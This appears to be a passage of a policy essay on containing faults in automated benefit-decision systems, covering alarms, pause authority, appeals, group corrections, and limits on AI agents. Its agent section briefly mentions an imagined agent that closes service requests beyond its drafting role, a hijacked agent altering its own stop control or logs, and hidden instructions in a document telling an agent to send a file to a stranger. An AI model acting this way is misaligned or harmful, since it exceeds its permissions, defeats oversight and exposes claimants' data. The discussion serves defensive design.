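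Alarms on total refusals miss faults that affect small groups. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 claimants have cerebral palsy and the system starts to refuse all of them, instead of the usual 15. The total rises by 35, which is close to ordinary variation, but an alarm for that diagnosis alone would go off on the first day. But more alarms also mean more false alarms. With 100 set this way, chance will trigger about one a week, and staff who find nothing for months may stop investigating.

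An alarm also fails if managers see the result that triggers it as good news. Robodebt was meant to find more debts, so a jump in debts looked like success. Before launch, an agency should write down what rise would count as a warning.

Someone then needs the power to stop the system. National Law Review reports that senior technology officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will have the authority to suspend or terminate AI uses that fail the minimum safeguards. That authority enforces compliance, but an agency also needs someone who can act on the harm itself when a fault occurs on a Saturday night. If the system runs around the clock, keeping one person on duty takes about five employees, so it may be cheaper to let the system issue refusals only during office hours.

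Officials may also hesitate to pause a system. Someone who pauses one that turns out to be fine gets blamed for the backlog, while responsibility for letting a system run is spread over many people. One remedy is to let any supervisor pause the system for a day without a full justification, and to require a senior official's signature to restart it.

Stopping a system is safe only if something else can take over. When CMS found the Medicaid fault, it could tell states to pause the removals, because doing nothing kept people insured. A system that handles new claims is harder to pause. If staff need half an hour per claim, replacing software that decides 5,000 a day would take about 360 people, and no agency keeps that many in reserve. An agency could keep 18 people in reserve to decide the 250 most urgent claims each day. The rest would wait, and after ten days without the software the queue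 would hold 47,500 claims. If the software can handle 500 claims a day more than usual after it restarts, clearing the queue would take 95 days.

If only the latest version of the software is faulty and the old one is still available, switching back is much faster. The reserve staff also need regular practice in deciding claims without the software.

### Appeals help those who file them

M-25-21 requires agencies to provide human review and appeal. They can use their existing process for this, and they should avoid putting unnecessary burdens on the person seeking review. OMB wants the review to be "timely" but doesn't define the word.

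An appeal can shorten the harm to one person, but it doesn't limit how many people a fault reaches. Many never appeal, some because they don't understand the decision letter or are too ill to respond, and others because they assume the government must be right. In Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of refused requests for treatment approval in 2023, according to the health research group KFF. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that people appealed. The other refusals were probably sounder on average, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them were right.

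If the same 12% of the 3,000 people in the earlier example appealed and all of them won, 2,640 people would still have a wrong refusal. If the agency waited for the outcomes of those appeals, it would also learn of the failure too late. It can learn much sooner by recording the reason for each appeal on the day it arrives and looking for clusters.

A better rule is that when one appeal reveals a fault in the system, the agency corrects the decisions for everyone affected, whether or not they appealed. Australia's Robodebt agencies, by contrast, corrected only the case of the person who had won. In the Medicaid case, CMS required every state to check for the fault. It reported that 30 states, counting the District of Columbia, had the fault and had to pause removals on paperwork grounds for the people affected unless they could ensure that nobody eligible would lose coverage. The nearly 500,000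 people who had lost coverage were due to get it back without each having to prove that the software was wrong, though restored coverage doesn't undo the harm of leaving an illness untreated for months.

To correct a whole group of decisions, the agency needs a record of which software version decided each case and what information it used. It can then run the repaired version on all 150,000 decisions from the bad month and list those that change. If the software uses a language model, some answers would change on a second run even without the repair, so staff have to check the list. If the list has 3,000 decisions and each takes half an hour to check, the work comes to 1,500 hours, or about $60,000 at $40 an hour. Handling 360 individual appeals at four hours each would take nearly as long and help far fewer people.

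Social Security can already reopen a disability insurance decision for any reason within 12 months and for good cause within four years, even though agencies sometimes object that decisions have to become final at some point. Those limits are another reason to detect faults early. When a fault has wrongly given people money, the agency should fix future payments without billing recipients for an error they couldn't have seen.

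### Limits on AI agents

An AI agent can act on its own mistake before anyone has reviewed it, and one mistaken step can set off others in connected systems. The guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued with the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and four other agencies, tells organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

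An agency can first limit what an agent is able to do. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends letting an agent only read and draft where possible, and adding the power to send or change things only for the step that needs it. An agent that asks hospitals for a disability claimant's records needs the claimant's name, the hospital's address and one form, but not bank details or the power to email anyone else. If a document it reads contains hidden instructions to send the file to a stranger, the agent will have no way to follow them. But someone has to set permissions for each task, and if they are too tight, frustrated staff may ask for broad access instead.

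Permissions can also allow more than they seem to. The Canadian guide describes an imagined agent that drafts replies to service requests. During a busy period it starts to close requests, because some reply actions in the ticketing system also mark a request as resolved. Some clients never get full service. In the safer version, the agent pauses automatically if it tries anything that resembles closing a request, staff can stop it with one click, and they have already tested how to reopen requests. An agency should therefore test what each permitted action sets off in other systems.

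The next question is which actions need a person's approval. Governments have given similar answers:

- The Government of Canada wants a confirmation step for any action that changes a system's state, such as spending or updating records, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action "trivially reversible".
- Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a June 2026 supplement to Australia's technical standard, people must be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. The agency also requires designers to plan for kill switches and for fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks.
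- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Insights Integrated Agents*, British guidance, rules out critical decisions by agents without "human expert insight".
- At the Pentagon, AI-generated changes to software functions that are critical to security or safety have needed human approval since September 8, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

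Of these, the Canadian rule requires the most approvals. If an agent takes 50,000 actions a day and a tenth of them change something that isn't trivial to undo, staff would need to confirm 5,000. At two minutes each, that would take about 24 people, who would probably soon be clicking "yes" by habit. If the agency requires approval only for actions whose effects nobody can undo, and those are 1% of the total, six people can spend five minutes on each of the 500.

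The narrower rule is better as long as the agency judges reversibility from the claimant's side. An official can restart a stopped payment in seconds, but the claimant may already have missed the rent. For the disability program, the rule might work like this:

| Action by the agent | Can anyone undo the effect? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file and draft a letter | Yes, the draft goes no further | No approval, but a log of what it read |
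| Ask a hospital for records | Mostly, though the hospital learns of the claim | Approved hospitals only, with a daily maximum |
| Move a claim forward in the queue | Yes | Daily maximum and an automatic way back |
| Change the bank account for payments | Not once the money has gone to a thief | A person confirms with the claimant |
| Stop a monthly payment | Not fully, because rent and medicine can't wait | An official decides |
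| Delete a record or a log | Often not | A person approves each request |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It also suggests that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate importance. That helps little if all the agents run on the same model, because they will tend to miss the same things.

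Small reversible actions can still do serious harm in large numbers, so an agent also needs a speed limit. The exposure formula works in minutes as well as days. If an agent wrongly updates 200 records a minute and staff take 15 minutes to stop it, they have 3,000 records to repair. A limit of 20 a minute would reduce that to 300, but the agent would also do its correct work at a tenth of the speed.

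The stop control and the logs have to be outside the agent, because staff can't rely on either if a faulty or hijacked agent can change it. The Canadian guide also calls for a named person to be accountable for each agent, with a deputy for absences. If that person leaves and nobody takes over, the department should pause the agent. The guide suggests measuring how long staff take to pause an agent, how long they take to fix the problem, and how many cases the problem affected. A department could measure all three in a drill before launch and use the results in the formula.

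### What strict limits cost

Limiting how many claims software may decide reduces the harm a fault can do, but it also delays help for people who qualify. Suppose a program receives 5,000 claims a day and should approve 3,500 of them, and software decides 40 days sooner than staff would. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that wrongly refuses 1,500 people a day for 30 days. The fault would harm 45,000 people, which averages out at 450 a year. If the agency let the software decide only 300 claims a day, about 3,300 people who qualify would go through the slow process every working day, and more than 800,000 people a year would get their money 40 days later. Even if a wrongful refusal is 100 times as bad as the delay, the cap would do far more harm than it prevents.

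The size of a failure matters as well as the average harm, though, because each person's harm grows with the number of others waiting to appeal. If 45,000 people lose benefits at once and the agency can hear 1,000 appeals a month, the last of them will wait almost four years for a hearing, while one person refused by mistake in an ordinary month might wait two months. The 1% is also a guess, which nobody can check because the fault has never happened. A ceiling of 300 limits the harm whether the true chance is 1% or 20%.

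The agency can keep most of both advantages by limiting only the refusals. It sends approvals at once and the 1,500 refusals in five batches of 300, checking ten cases before each batch. At half an hour per case, the checks take fewer than four people a day. Refused claimants get their letters a few hours later, which does them almost no harm.

An agency that sets a limit like this still needs a limit on the error rate. At five batches a day, a system that wrongly refuses five people per batch would wrong more than 6,000 people in a year of working days, but it would stay under the ceiling of 300 for a long time if the checkers often missed its mistakes.

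The Pentagon has recently dealt with the opposite worry, that caution itself does harm. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September order on drone defenses that requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Every approval hurdle gets an owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. A benefits agency could treat its caps the same way, giving each one an owner and an expiry date and publishing how many people are waiting because of it. Delay is a risk there too, since some claimants die before they get a final decision. But delay hurts the people who should be approved, so it is a reason to lift caps on approvals, not to issue refusals faster.
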